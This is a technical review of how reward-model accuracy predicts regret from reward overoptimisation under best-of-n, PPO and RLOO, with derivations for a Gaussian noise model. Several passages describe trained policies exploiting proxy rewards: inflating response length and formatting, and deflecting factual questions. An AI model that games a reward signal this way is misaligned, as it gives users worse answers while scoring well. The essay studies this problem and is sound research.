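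Best-of-n against the gold reward is a reasonable stand-in for the best policy within the KL limit. Beirami and colleagues cite later work by Yang and colleagues showing that best-of-n asymptotically achieves the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. However, it covers a limited range of KL divergence. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, while best-of-n with 1,280 samples reaches only about 6.2 nats. It can therefore miss flaws in a proxy that appear only at around 10 nats.

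### The PPO runs

PPO trains a separate policy for each reward model. A second network, the critic, predicts the policy's expected score on each prompt. The update makes responses that score above this prediction more likely and limits how much the policy can change in one step. Wen and colleagues use the OpenRLHF software with responses of up to 1,024 tokens, training batches of 64, and learning rates of $10^{-6}$ for the policy and $10^{-5}$ for the critic. All ten reward models then score responses from the ten trained policies and the base policy, which gives every average needed for the 90 NDRs.

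The KL penalty is set to zero, following Gao and colleagues. In their experiments, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty, so adding a penalty worked like stopping early. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to other settings.

A zero penalty also helps when the reward models differ in scale. Doubling all of a proxy's scores doesn't change their order, but it halves the weight of a fixed KL penalty relative to the reward, so the same penalty can restrain two runs quite differently. Without a penalty, scale probably matters little, because Adam, the optimiser Gao and colleagues used, adjusts for the overall size of the loss.

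Wen and colleagues also tried other penalties. The rank correlation between accuracy and NDR was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.1, while a penalty of 0.5 could make training collapse. They think a moderate penalty keeps the policy closer to where it started, where accuracy is more informative. But with larger penalties, the policy trained on the most accurate proxy tended to rank lower among the policies, so the penalty did not make accuracy a better guide for picking the single best reward model.

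### Cost

Wen and colleagues count 34,982,400 samplings and scorings for the best-of-n experiment (2,733 × 1,280 × 10). All ten reward models select from responses generated by the same base policy, so about 3.5 million responses would be enough, with each scored once by each model. An eleventh reward model would then require about 3.5 million more scores but no new responses.

With policy gradient training, each new reward model needs at least one new training run, and several if the researcher wants to know how much the runs vary. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models three times on each of 13 reward models, which took 156 runs in their main experiment alone. They chose RLOO over PPO partly because it uses fewer resources.

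### Equal settings and the amount of optimisation

The NDR is meaningful only if the proxy run and the gold run use all the same settings. If the gold run used n = 1,280 and the proxy run used n = 16, some of the gap in gold reward would come from the smaller n rather than from the proxy. For best-of-n, using the same settings also gives nearly the same KL divergence, because the formula depends only on n. With PPO, one reward model can move the policy much further from its starting point than another, even with the same learning rate and number of steps.

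For that reason, a regret needs to be reported with the amount of optimisation that produced it. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, for example, the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. They also trained a policy with the off-the-shelf version of the same proxy, which had not learned from the gold reward's labels. That policy's rating had a lower peak, but it was 542 at the step where the first policy's was 501. Anyone who compared only the final policies would conclude that training the proxy on those labels had done harm.

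Reporting only the peak is also inadequate, because a developer without access to the gold reward wouldn't know when to stop. It is better to record the whole run. Ono and colleagues measured KL divergence every 50 steps, along with the proxy's accuracy on the policy's current responses. Wen and colleagues' table of PPO settings doesn't list the number of training steps or the KL divergence reached, so it is hard to tell how much optimisation was behind their PPO results.

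Comparing best-of-n with PPO is harder, because KL divergence doesn't measure the amount of optimisation in the same way for both. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing them by proxy score instead. By that measure the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, and its gold reward later peaked higher.

### When the ratio misleads

The NDR is unreliable when its denominator, the gold run's gain, is small. Suppose chance can shift the gain from any training run by up to 0.05 in either direction. With a gold gain of 1.00 and a proxy gain of 0.70, the measured NDR stays between 0.62 and 0.79. With gains of 0.10 and 0.07, the true NDR is still 0.7, but the measured value can be anywhere from 0.13 to 2.4. If the gold run ends below the base policy, every proxy that improved the policy gets a negative NDR. Wen and colleagues found more extreme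 NDRs under PPO than under best-of-n, which is what unstable denominators would produce, though they don't examine the cause. A researcher should look at the raw gains before the ratios and set a minimum for the denominator in advance.

Noise in a single training run also affects many data points. When ten reward models take turns as the gold, each trained policy serves as the proxy's policy in nine of the 90 pairs and as the reference in nine others, so one unlucky run distorts 18 of them. The results of Wen and colleagues may show such noise. Their main PPO experiment gave a rank correlation of 0.61 between accuracy and NDR, but the zero-penalty row of their penalty comparison, with the same reward models and nominally the same setup, has 0.48. They don't explain the difference. If it comes from repeating the training, differences of about 0.1 between PPO correlations mean very little.

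The scale of the gold reward is a smaller problem. Multiplying all gold scores by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the NDR unchanged because the constants cancel. This matters when reward models trained with different amounts of label noise are each used as the gold reward, since noisier labels shrink the gaps between scores and would make raw losses look smaller. But the NDR does not correct for uneven scales within one gold reward. If its scores range widely on coding prompts and barely vary on chat prompts, the average mostly reflects coding. The win rate avoids this because it counts every prompt equally.

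An NDR above 1 means that optimising against the proxy raised the gold reward more than optimising against the gold reward itself did. This is impossible for best-of-n from a shared pool of responses, because selecting by gold reward already gives the highest-scoring response to every prompt. A value above 1 there points to a bug or to separate samples for the two runs. Under PPO it can happen by chance or because the gold run was badly optimised. Shang and colleagues prove that a wrong reward can sometimes train a policy faster than the gold reward. A badly optimised gold run also raises the NDR of every other proxy that has a positive gain and is compared with it.

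Tuning only the gold run until it does well would give a better reference but break the rule of equal settings. It is fairer to try the same range of settings for every reward model, gold and proxy alike, and for each one keep the policy that scores highest on the reward it was trained on. This multiplies the number of runs, and the policy kept for a proxy may be the one that exploited it most, which is also a risk for developers who tune against a reward model.

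## Correlating accuracy with regret and testing the result

Every pairing of a gold reward with a proxy now has an accuracy and an NDR. If accuracy is a useful guide, proxies with higher accuracy should have higher NDRs. Wen and colleagues found that they usually do. Shang and colleagues, working with public reward models, found a much weaker relationship that was sometimes negative.

### The baseline on RewardBench

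Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench's original prompts and responses, and used the same prompts to optimise and judge the policies. A pair counts as correct if the proxy and the gold reward rank its two responses in the same order, regardless of the benchmark's own label. This setup gives accuracy two advantages that it lacks when a developer consults a leaderboard. The test labels come from the same function that later scores the policies, so they contain no annotator mistakes, and the policies are judged on the test prompts.

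| Relation between accuracy and NDR | Best-of-n | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The Pearson correlation uses the values themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Kendall's τ is the easiest to interpret, because (1 + τ)/2 is the chance that two data points fall in the same order on both measures. Of two random points, the one with the higher accuracy also has the higher NDR about 83% of the time under best-of-n and 73% of the time under PPO, compared with 50% for guessing.

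A developer usually wants only the best reward model and doesn't care how the others rank. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) fits that situation better. For each gold reward, take the proxy with the highest accuracy and see where its policy ranks among the nine policies by NDR. First place scores 1, second place 1/2, third place 1/3 and so on, and the MRR is the average of these scores over the gold rewards. Picking a proxy at random would give

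$$\frac{1}{9}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{9}\right) \approx 0.31,$$

so 0.633 and 0.517 are both better than chance. If the ten gold rewards gave independent results, the MRR of a random picker would have a standard deviation of about 0.085. The PPO figure would then be a little over two standard deviations above chance. The gold rewards share the same policies, though, so the evidence is weaker than that.

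An MRR also gives little information about how bad the bad picks are. The most accurate proxy could reach 0.633 by coming first for three gold rewards, second for six and third for one. It could also reach 0.633 by coming first for five, second for one, third for one and sixth for three. A developer would be comfortable with the first record but probably not with the second.

The Pearson correlations indicate how much regret varies at a fixed accuracy. Squaring them gives the share of the variance in NDR that a straight line accounts for, which is 57% under best-of-n and 41% under PPO. If the scatter around the line is about even, the NDRs of equally accurate proxies still have 66% of the overall standard deviation under best-of-n and 77% under PPO. For example, if the overall standard deviation were 0.20, it would be about 0.13 among equally accurate proxies under best-of-n and 0.15 under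 PPO. Knowing a proxy's accuracy therefore reduces the standard deviation of its NDR by about a third at most.

Wen and colleagues' plots also show quite different NDRs within narrow bands of accuracy. They call the correlation "positive but weak" in their conference slides. A correlation of 0.75 isn't weak by most conventions, but it would be of limited use to a developer.

They expected best-of-n to be more predictable than PPO because it is more local and stable, choosing among responses the base policy already gives. Noise may also explain some of the difference. Best-of-n involves no training, while each PPO policy depends partly on chance in its training run, and random error in the NDRs lowers their correlation with accuracy. If a third of the variance in the PPO NDRs were training noise, a true correlation of 0.75 would be measured as 0.61. The gap between the two methods could therefore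 exist even if accuracy were equally informative about both.

### How precise the correlations are

The 90 data points are not independent, because they all come from the same ten reward models. If they were independent, the correlation of 0.753 would have a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.83. Each gold reward has only nine proxies, and a correlation of 0.75 on nine points has an interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.94. For the PPO correlation of 0.61, the nine-point interval is −0.09 to 0.91, which includes zero. The real uncertainty is somewhere between these two cases, since using each model in turn as the gold reward adds some information, but much less than 80 new proxies would.

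Wen and colleagues don't state whether they pooled all 90 pairs into one correlation or computed one for each gold reward and averaged the ten. The choice could matter quite a lot. Suppose a gold reward with many flipped labels has low accuracies and low NDRs with all nine of its proxies, and a clean gold reward has high ones. Pooling the pairs would then produce a positive correlation even if accuracy didn't predict which of the nine proxies was best for either gold reward. A developer has only one set of true preferences, so can't use such a correlation.

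Resampling the ten reward models instead of the 90 pairs, and recomputing the correlation each time, would give a better interval. Adding more reward models would help most. An experiment with one gold reward needs about 25 independent proxy reward models for a measured correlation of 0.75 to have an interval that stays above 0.5.

The PPO results also include a rough repeat, because the zero-penalty row of Wen and colleagues' KL-penalty comparison should match the main experiment.

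| KL penalty | Spearman | Pearson | MRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, main experiment | 0.610 | 0.640 | 0.517 |
| 0, penalty comparison | 0.484 | 0.698 | 0.516 |
| 0.01 | 0.501 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 0.05 | 0.669 | 0.746 | 0.396 |
| 0.10 | 0.627 | 0.627 | 0.375 |

The Spearman correlation falls between the two zero-penalty rows, but the Pearson correlation rises and the MRR barely changes. This looks more like noise than a systematic change in the setup. Anyone quoting the PPO result should probably say "about 0.5 to 0.6" rather than 0.610.

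The noise also weakens the case that a moderate penalty makes accuracy more informative. The Spearman correlation at a penalty of 0.05 is 0.185 higher than with no penalty if the no-penalty value is 0.484, but only 0.059 higher if that value is 0.610. The MRR falls steadily as the penalty grows, and at penalties of 0.05 and 0.10 it is within one standard deviation of the 0.31 expected from random picking. At these penalties, accuracy still ranks the proxies fairly well overall, but choosing the most accurate one is hardly better than choosing at random. Wen and colleagues suggest that the penalty limits how far the reward can rise, which makes it less likely that the best proxy yields the best policy.

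The correlation also depends on how different the proxies are, which may be why Wen and colleagues found a lower one for the similar models trained on different amounts of data. A standard correction for restricted range shows how large this effect can be. Let $r$ be the correlation over a wide set of proxies, and let a narrower set have accuracies whose standard deviation is $u$ times as large. If the underlying line and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation in the narrower set is

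$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

With $r = 0.75$, halving the spread of accuracies lowers the correlation to 0.49, and cutting the spread to a third lowers it to 0.35. Each percentage point of accuracy still predicts the same change in regret, but the accuracies differ by fewer points, so they explain less of its variation. Reward models near the top of a leaderboard have a similarly narrow spread of accuracies, so even the baseline result would justify only modest confidence in choosing between them.

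### Public reward models and policy gradient training

In an experiment closer to a developer's real choice, Shang and colleagues took 13 finished reward models with a wide range of scores on RewardBench 2 and trained four language models against each with RLOO, three times per combination. The language models were Llama-3.2 instruction models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. ArmoRM, a public reward model not among the 13, served as the gold reward that labelled the test pairs and scored the trained policies.

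They measured accuracy on examples from the policies' own training prompts, which should make it as relevant as possible. For each language model, they then ranked the 13 reward models by accuracy and by the average gain in gold reward. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. Results with GRPO instead of RLOO were similar. So were the gains in gold reward on test prompts, which rules out poor generalisation from the training prompts as the cause. (Their harm-aware version of accuracy, which forgives errors unlikely to hurt training, usually did better but also stayed below 0.4.)

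The study has no policy trained on the gold reward, so it reports gains instead of NDRs. For a given language model, this doesn't affect the Spearman correlation, because computing NDRs would divide every gain by the same positive number, the gain from the gold run, and so leave the ranking unchanged.

A correlation computed from only 13 reward models is imprecise. The 95% interval is about −0.19 to 0.78 for a correlation of 0.4, and about −0.55 to 0.55 for a correlation of zero. For any single language model, Shang and colleagues' results are therefore not clearly incompatible with Wen and colleagues' PPO result. Low correlations for all four language models are stronger evidence than a low correlation for one. But the four correlations are based on the same 13 reward models and gold reward, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent experiments would provide.

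If the difference is real, the most likely cause is that the two sets of proxies have different sources of error. Among Wen and colleagues' ten models, label noise probably lowers accuracy and most other measures of quality together. The 13 public models come from different developers, so one can be more accurate than another and still have a flaw that training exploits.

The spread of a reward model's scores may be one of these other differences. Shang and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues showing that policy gradient training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to most of the policy's responses. Accuracy doesn't measure this spread, because it depends only on which response scores higher. An optimiser such as Adam can compensate for scores that are close together on every prompt, but not for scores that are close on some prompts and far apart on others. This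 problem would be harder to notice with flipped labels, because label noise reduces accuracy and shrinks score gaps at the same time, so accuracy would appear to predict the effects of both.

The optimiser matters as well. RLOO is a policy gradient method, so its result should be compared with the PPO correlation of 0.5 to 0.6, not with 0.753. Wen and colleagues also found a positive but uneven relationship when they used public reward models for best-of-32 sampling, which suggests that accuracy can remain informative about public models under light selection. Malik and colleagues found benchmark scores more useful for best-of-n than for PPO. Neither of the two regret-style studies separates the effect of the optimiser from that of the proxies. Running best-of-n with the 13 public reward models, or RLOO with the ten label-flipped ones, would separate these effects with a moderate amount of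 compute.

The choice of test pairs is a less likely explanation, because Shang and colleagues used examples from the training prompts, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains even less well.

### Checking the gold reward

All these correlations are relative to a gold reward that is itself a model, and its quirks could make accuracy look better or worse than it is. Shang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different gold reward and report similar trends. They also report similar trends when they replaced the gold reward's scores of the finished policies with win rates from a GPT model acting as judge. The weak correlations are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of ArmoRM, but a preference shared by both gold models and the GPT judge, such as one for long answers, could still affect all three versions of the analysis.

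Wen and colleagues' MT-Bench check uses GPT-4o grades instead of a synthetic gold reward. The relationship stays positive, which is reassuring, but the check covers only light optimisation. With n = 32, best-of-n reaches at most about 2.5 nats, compared with 6.2 in the main experiment, and reward models often differ most after heavier optimisation. MT-Bench also has only 80 questions, so some of the fluctuation between reward models with similar accuracy could be noise in the grades.

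Wang and colleagues tested their gold reward more thoroughly. It averages the scores of two public reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Qwen3-8B and the other on Llama-3.1-8B, after putting the scores on a common scale. Averaging should cancel some of the errors specific to one pretrained model. The two models' scores correlate at 0.925 on ordinary responses, but that agreement is less impressive because both models come from the same developer and presumably learned from much the same preference data.

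Comparison with outside judges is more informative. On 444 response pairs, two Gemma 4 models agreed with the gold reward 85.4% and 86.4% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed on 87.0% of the pairs it decided, but it often chose the same position after the order of the responses was reversed. Counting those cases as half an agreement lowers its rate to about 79%. On a separate set of 294 pairs, the two Gemma judges agreed with each other 89% of the time. The gold reward thus matches each Gemma judge almost as well as they match each other, which is about as much as this kind of check can show.

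Shared pretraining was a particular concern because the gold models belong to the same families as two of the three kinds of proxy. Wang and colleagues found that the Qwen-based gold model favoured Qwen responses by only about 0.05 standard deviations relative to the Llama-based one, and that each proxy's correlations with the two gold models differed by at most 0.03. These checks compare the gold models with each other, so they would not detect a bias that both models share.

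Agreement on ordinary pairs doesn't ensure agreement about optimised policies, where regret is measured. Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough test. In their runs with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, the gold reward started just under 0.5 standard deviations above the reference and ended at 1.67. It reached 2.24 when they trained the same policy on the gold reward directly, which gives an NDR of about 0.7. The two Gemma judges preferred the proxy-trained policy's responses to those of the base policy 66.6% of the time, and the gold-trained policy's 75.7% of the time. Measured from 50%, the proxy run achieved about 65% of the gold run's gain, which is close to the NDR calculated from the gold reward.

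Another set of runs fits less well. In these runs, Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score for about 8% of training responses, chosen because two proxies disagreed about them, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the response by too much. The final gold reward was again 1.67, but the judges' win rate rose to 73.1%, a gain about 90% as large as the gold-trained policy's. Using the gold reward in training should, if anything, inflate the gold score more than the judges' win rate, but only the win rate improved. A gold reward that agrees with judges on 86% of ordinary pairs can therefore still miss a sizeable difference between two finished policies.

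### Proxies with the same accuracy

Comparing proxies with the same accuracy shows what accuracy misses more directly than correlating accuracy with regret across many proxies. Wang and colleagues did this with a Qwen and a Llama proxy. When trained on 20,000 pairs each, their Qwen proxy reached an accuracy of 86.6% and their Llama proxy 79.7%. They therefore trained another Qwen proxy on 3,000 pairs, and compared a Qwen and a Llama proxy that both scored 79.8%. They used each proxy to train a Qwen policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama policy with 1 billion, with RLOO and three runs for each combination of proxy and policy.

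Their main measure is the capture index, the share of the gain in proxy reward that has no matching gain in gold reward:

$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}.$$

It is 0 if the gold and proxy rewards have improved equally, 1 if the gold reward hasn't improved, and negative if the gold reward has improved more than the proxy reward. Unlike the NDR, it doesn't compare the policy with one trained on the gold reward, so it measures how misleading the proxy's score has become but doesn't directly measure how much gold reward was lost.

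| Policy | Proxy | Best-of-n, 4 nats | RLOO, 4 nats | RLOO, end of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

Under best-of-n, the capture indices of the equally accurate proxies differ by only 0.04 for one policy and 0.03 for the other. Under RLOO, at the same KL divergence as best-of-n, the indices differ by 0.28 for both policies, and the Llama proxy does better each time. This fits the correlations, in which accuracy predicted the outcome better for best-of-n than for policy gradient training. Since the KL divergence is the same, it can't explain the difference between the methods.

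By the end of training, after more than 100 nats, the differences between the proxies have shrunk to 0.02 and 0.05, and the policy matters more than the proxy. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher values for the Llama policy to its weaker starting point, which leaves less real improvement available from training. Researchers who measured only the final policies would conclude that equally accurate proxies are about equally misleading, while those who stopped at 4 nats would conclude that they are not. Two matched proxies are too few to establish either conclusion for reward models in general.

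Larger differences in proxy quality did show up clearly. The average capture index for best-of-64 fell from 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 0.25 for those trained on 20,000 and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. More data normally makes a reward model more accurate, so this indirectly supports using accuracy to separate good reward models from poor ones.

Policies with similar final capture indices also behaved very differently. The Qwen policy's average response grew from about 220 tokens to 420 with the Qwen proxy and to 847 with the Llama proxy. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unmatched proxy reward in the first case and at most 4% in the second. The original Llama policy answered 35% of 300 factual questions correctly. After training, it answered 30% correctly with the Qwen proxy and 2% with the Llama proxy, because in the latter case it deflected nearly all of them. The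 two proxies had the same accuracy, and the capture indices of these two policies differ by only 0.05, so a developer could not have spotted the problem from either number.

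## What accuracy predicts when reward errors are random noise

Proxies with the same accuracy can lead to different regret because they make different kinds of mistakes. If every proxy's mistakes were random noise, and only the amount of noise differed, accuracy would determine regret. Wen and colleagues work out part of this case and compare it with their best-of-n results.

### Regressional Goodhart

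Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind it, and Wen and colleagues consider the regressional one the most fundamental. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is the true goal plus noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the correlation is imperfect, so the tallest candidates are usually less exceptional in ability than in height. Similarly, the response with the highest proxy score probably has a positive error, even if the errors average zero over all responses.

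Extremal Goodhart is a different mechanism, in which the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values, as with the proxy that learned to prefer ever longer answers. *Embedded Agency* compares the two mechanisms to interpolation and extrapolation. The simple model leaves the extremal kind out and assumes that

$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{gold}} + z,$$

where the gold reward is normal with standard deviation $\sigma_g$, the noise $z$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma_z$, and the two are independent. Both have a mean of zero.

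### From noise to accuracy

The proxy misorders a pair when the difference in noise outweighs the difference in gold reward. Wen and colleagues average the chance of this over all possible gaps $x$ in gold reward:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\sigma_g\sqrt{\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/4\sigma_g^2}\; \Phi\!\left(-\frac{x}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_z}\right) dx.$$

The first factor is the density of a gap of size $x$ between two random responses. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and here it gives the chance that noise reverses such a gap. (Some intermediate lines of their derivation contain slips, including a missing factor of two, but the final integral is correct.)

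Wen and colleagues call the integral too complex to solve analytically and evaluate it numerically. In fact it has a closed form. The derivation is not in their paper, but it needs only a standard result about normal variables. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between gold and proxy reward across responses to the same prompt:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_z^2}}.$$

The gold gap and the proxy gap between two independent responses are also normal, with the same correlation $\rho$. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation $\rho$ are both positive with probability $1/4 + \arcsin(\rho)/2\pi$, and both negative equally often. The proxy is right in exactly these two cases, so

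$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

With no noise, $\rho$ is 1 and accuracy is 100%. When the noise varies as much as the gold reward, $\rho$ is 0.71 and accuracy is 75%.

### From accuracy to regret

Wen and colleagues measure overoptimization by the ratio of a policy's gold reward to its proxy reward. Their formula for it builds on a lemma of Gao and colleagues, which says that a response with proxy score $c$ has an average gold reward of

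$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_z^2}\; c = \rho^2 c.$$

The ratio is therefore $\rho^2$, the share of the variance in proxy scores that comes from the gold reward.

The NDR for best-of-n takes one more step. Let $m_n$ be the average of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.5 for n = 10 and 3.3 for n = 1,280. Proxy scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_g/\rho$, so the winning response has an average proxy score of $m_n\sigma_g/\rho$. Multiplying by $\rho^2$ gives its average gold reward, $\rho\, m_n \sigma_g$. Selecting by the gold reward itself would give $m_n\sigma_g$, and the base policy averages zero. Hence

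$$\text{NDR} = \frac{\rho\, m_n \sigma_g}{m_n \sigma_g} = \rho.$$

The factor $m_n$ cancels, so the NDR is the same for every n above 1. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had already stated this result for a measure called recovery, which has the same formula as the NDR. Combining it with the closed form for accuracy gives:

| Accuracy | NDR (ρ) | Gold reward / proxy reward (ρ²) |
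| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The last two columns measure different things. At 80% accuracy, only 65% of the policy's proxy reward is real, but the policy still gets 81% of the gain available from the gold reward. Shrinking every proxy score to 65% of its value would make the scores correct on average but wouldn't change their order, so best-of-n would pick the same responses with the same regret. Landesberg found much the same with real judges. Recalibrating their scores without changing the order raised the overall correlation with the reference scores by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed.

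Under these assumptions, accuracy determines regret exactly. The two invented proxies at the start, both 80% accurate, had NDRs of 0.97 and 0.09, but here both would have an NDR of 0.81. Shang and colleagues' objection that accuracy counts all wrong orderings as equally harmful doesn't apply in this model, because the amount of noise determines both how many pairs a proxy misorders and how wide the gaps in those pairs are. This result depends entirely on the noise model, since Sriraman and Block prove that pairwise error alone can't bound the loss of expected reward across all problems.

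The returns to accuracy also diminish. Going from 60% to 70% accuracy adds 0.28 to the NDR, but going from 80% to 90% adds only 0.14.

The gold reward also never falls as n grows, because $m_n$ keeps rising. It rises almost linearly with $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, since $m_n$ stays close to $1.3\,d$ for every n from 2 to 1,280. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, this makes $\alpha$ about $1.3\,\rho\,\sigma_g$ and $\beta$ about zero.

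For policy gradient training, the prediction depends on whether the two runs share a KL penalty or a final KL divergence. If both fully optimise reward minus the same KL penalty, independent noise contributes a separate factor to the formula for the best policy, so the distribution of gold reward is the same as after optimising the gold reward itself. The NDR is then 1, and the noise only increases the KL divergence, to about 1.5 times as much at 80% accuracy. If the runs instead stop at the same KL divergence, the NDR is $\rho$ again. Wen and colleagues' main PPO runs had no penalty and no fixed KL divergence, so neither prediction applies directly.

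### How well the model fits

We can use Landesberg's data to check the step from correlation to regret. Five language model judges each scored four candidate responses to about 500 prompts. Recovery compares the judge's top choice with the response rated highest by the reference scores included in the data.

| Judge | Within-prompt correlation (predicted recovery) | Observed recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
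| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.23 | 0.19 |

All five predictions are within six percentage points. That is a good result for such a crude model, though best-of-4 is very light selection.

Converting accuracy to correlation is less reliable when scores tie. In Landesberg's main experiment, with 5,000 prompts and GPT-5 as the judge, 67% of pairwise comparisons were ties. Among pairs without ties, the judge agreed with the reference scores 67.6% of the time. For that accuracy, the closed form predicts an NDR of 0.53, but the observed recovery was 0.21. Counting unresolved ties as half right lowers the accuracy to 55.2% and the prediction to 0.16, which is much closer. Ordinary reward models rarely give two responses the same score, so this is mainly a problem for language models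 that grade on a coarse scale.

Wen and colleagues plot their best-of-n results against the expected curve and find outliers. They also find that proxies with similar accuracy can differ considerably in overoptimization, and conclude that accuracy alone may not capture it. Some of the mismatch with the curve may come from normalising the reward scores before computing the ratio of gold to proxy reward. If that gives both sets of scores the same standard deviation, the model predicts a ratio of $\rho$, not $\rho^2$, and the points should lie above their curve. At 80% accuracy, the expected ratio would be 0.81 instead of 0.65.

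The model also assumes that the two responses in a test pair are random draws from the policy. RewardBench's pairs come from various models, and their gaps in gold reward may be wider. If they were twice as wide, a proxy with 80% accuracy on the policy's own responses would score 89% on the benchmark, and putting that score into the closed form would give an NDR of 0.94 instead of 0.81.

Neither problem explains why equally accurate proxies differ. Test-set noise is probably too small to explain it. With about 2,700 pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, and an error of that size changes the predicted NDR by about 0.015.

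Rotating the gold reward provides another check that doesn't depend on any curve. When gold and proxy are jointly normal, swapping them leaves both the accuracy and the best-of-n NDR unchanged. Wen and colleagues' NDRs lack this symmetry even under best-of-n, where training noise can't be the cause.

The clearest conflict with the noise model is in how the gold reward changes with n. The noise model predicts a steady rise. When the gold is the reward model trained on unflipped labels, Wen and colleagues see almost no drop as KL divergence grows, and they take this to mean that regressional Goodhart dominates. That reading is generous, because even a gold reward that levels off is evidence against the noise model. When the gold is the reward model trained on 15% flipped labels, the gold reward declines noticeably for nearly all proxies, which Wen and colleagues attribute to other forms of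 Goodhart's law.

### Noise that varies by prompt

A proxy may be reliable on some prompts and poor on others. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) uses a related model in which each prompt has its own signal-to-noise ratio, and therefore its own accuracy. Benchmark accuracy weights all prompts equally, while the NDR gives more weight to prompts where the gold reward varies widely.

Suppose a proxy is 90% accurate on half the prompts and 70% accurate on the other half, for an average of 80%. If the gold reward varies equally on all prompts, the NDR is 0.77. If it varies three times as much on the 90% prompts, the NDR is 0.86, and if it varies three times as much on the 70% prompts, the NDR is 0.68. Prompt-dependent noise can therefore produce outliers, but it can't make the gold reward rise and then fall, because the gain on each prompt is a constant times $m_n$.

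### Heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines whether optimising the measure ends up being useless or harmful.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when an optimiser keeps only responses whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. If the noise is independent of the gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average gold reward eventually returns to the base policy's level, because an extreme proxy score then almost always comes from an extreme error added to an ordinary gold reward. If the noise is independent with light enough tails and the gold reward has no upper limit, the average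 gold reward grows without limit.

Independent noise with any distribution can't lower the gold reward below the base policy's level, because a higher gold reward always makes a response more likely to pass the threshold. If a policy does worse than the base policy by more than chance would explain, that is therefore evidence that the errors depend on the response.

Actual reward models don't seem to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found the scores approximately normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but found none that would raise the average reward much without too much KL divergence. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the proxy's scores, not its errors, and it covers only a couple of small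 models.

### Noise that depends on the response

Normal noise can also cause overoptimization if its size depends on the gold reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the gold reward is standard normal. Responses with a gold reward between −1 and 1 get normal noise with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses get none. The noise averages zero at every level of gold reward. By direct calculation, this proxy orders about 70% of random pairs correctly, so the simple model would give it an NDR of 0.59 however hard the selection. The actual figures are quite different:

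| Share of responses kept | Average gold reward, selecting by proxy | Average gold reward, selecting by gold | NDR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37% | 0.74 | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 0.34 | 2.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.13% | 0.41 | 3.30 | 0.12 |

Light selection works well because the best responses have accurate scores. Under harder selection, most of the selected responses are mediocre ones with scores inflated by noise, because only noisy scores get that high. The average gold reward tends to 1, the top of the noisy range, rather than to zero as Kwa and colleagues state. The NDR still tends to zero because selecting by the gold reward itself keeps producing higher gold rewards.

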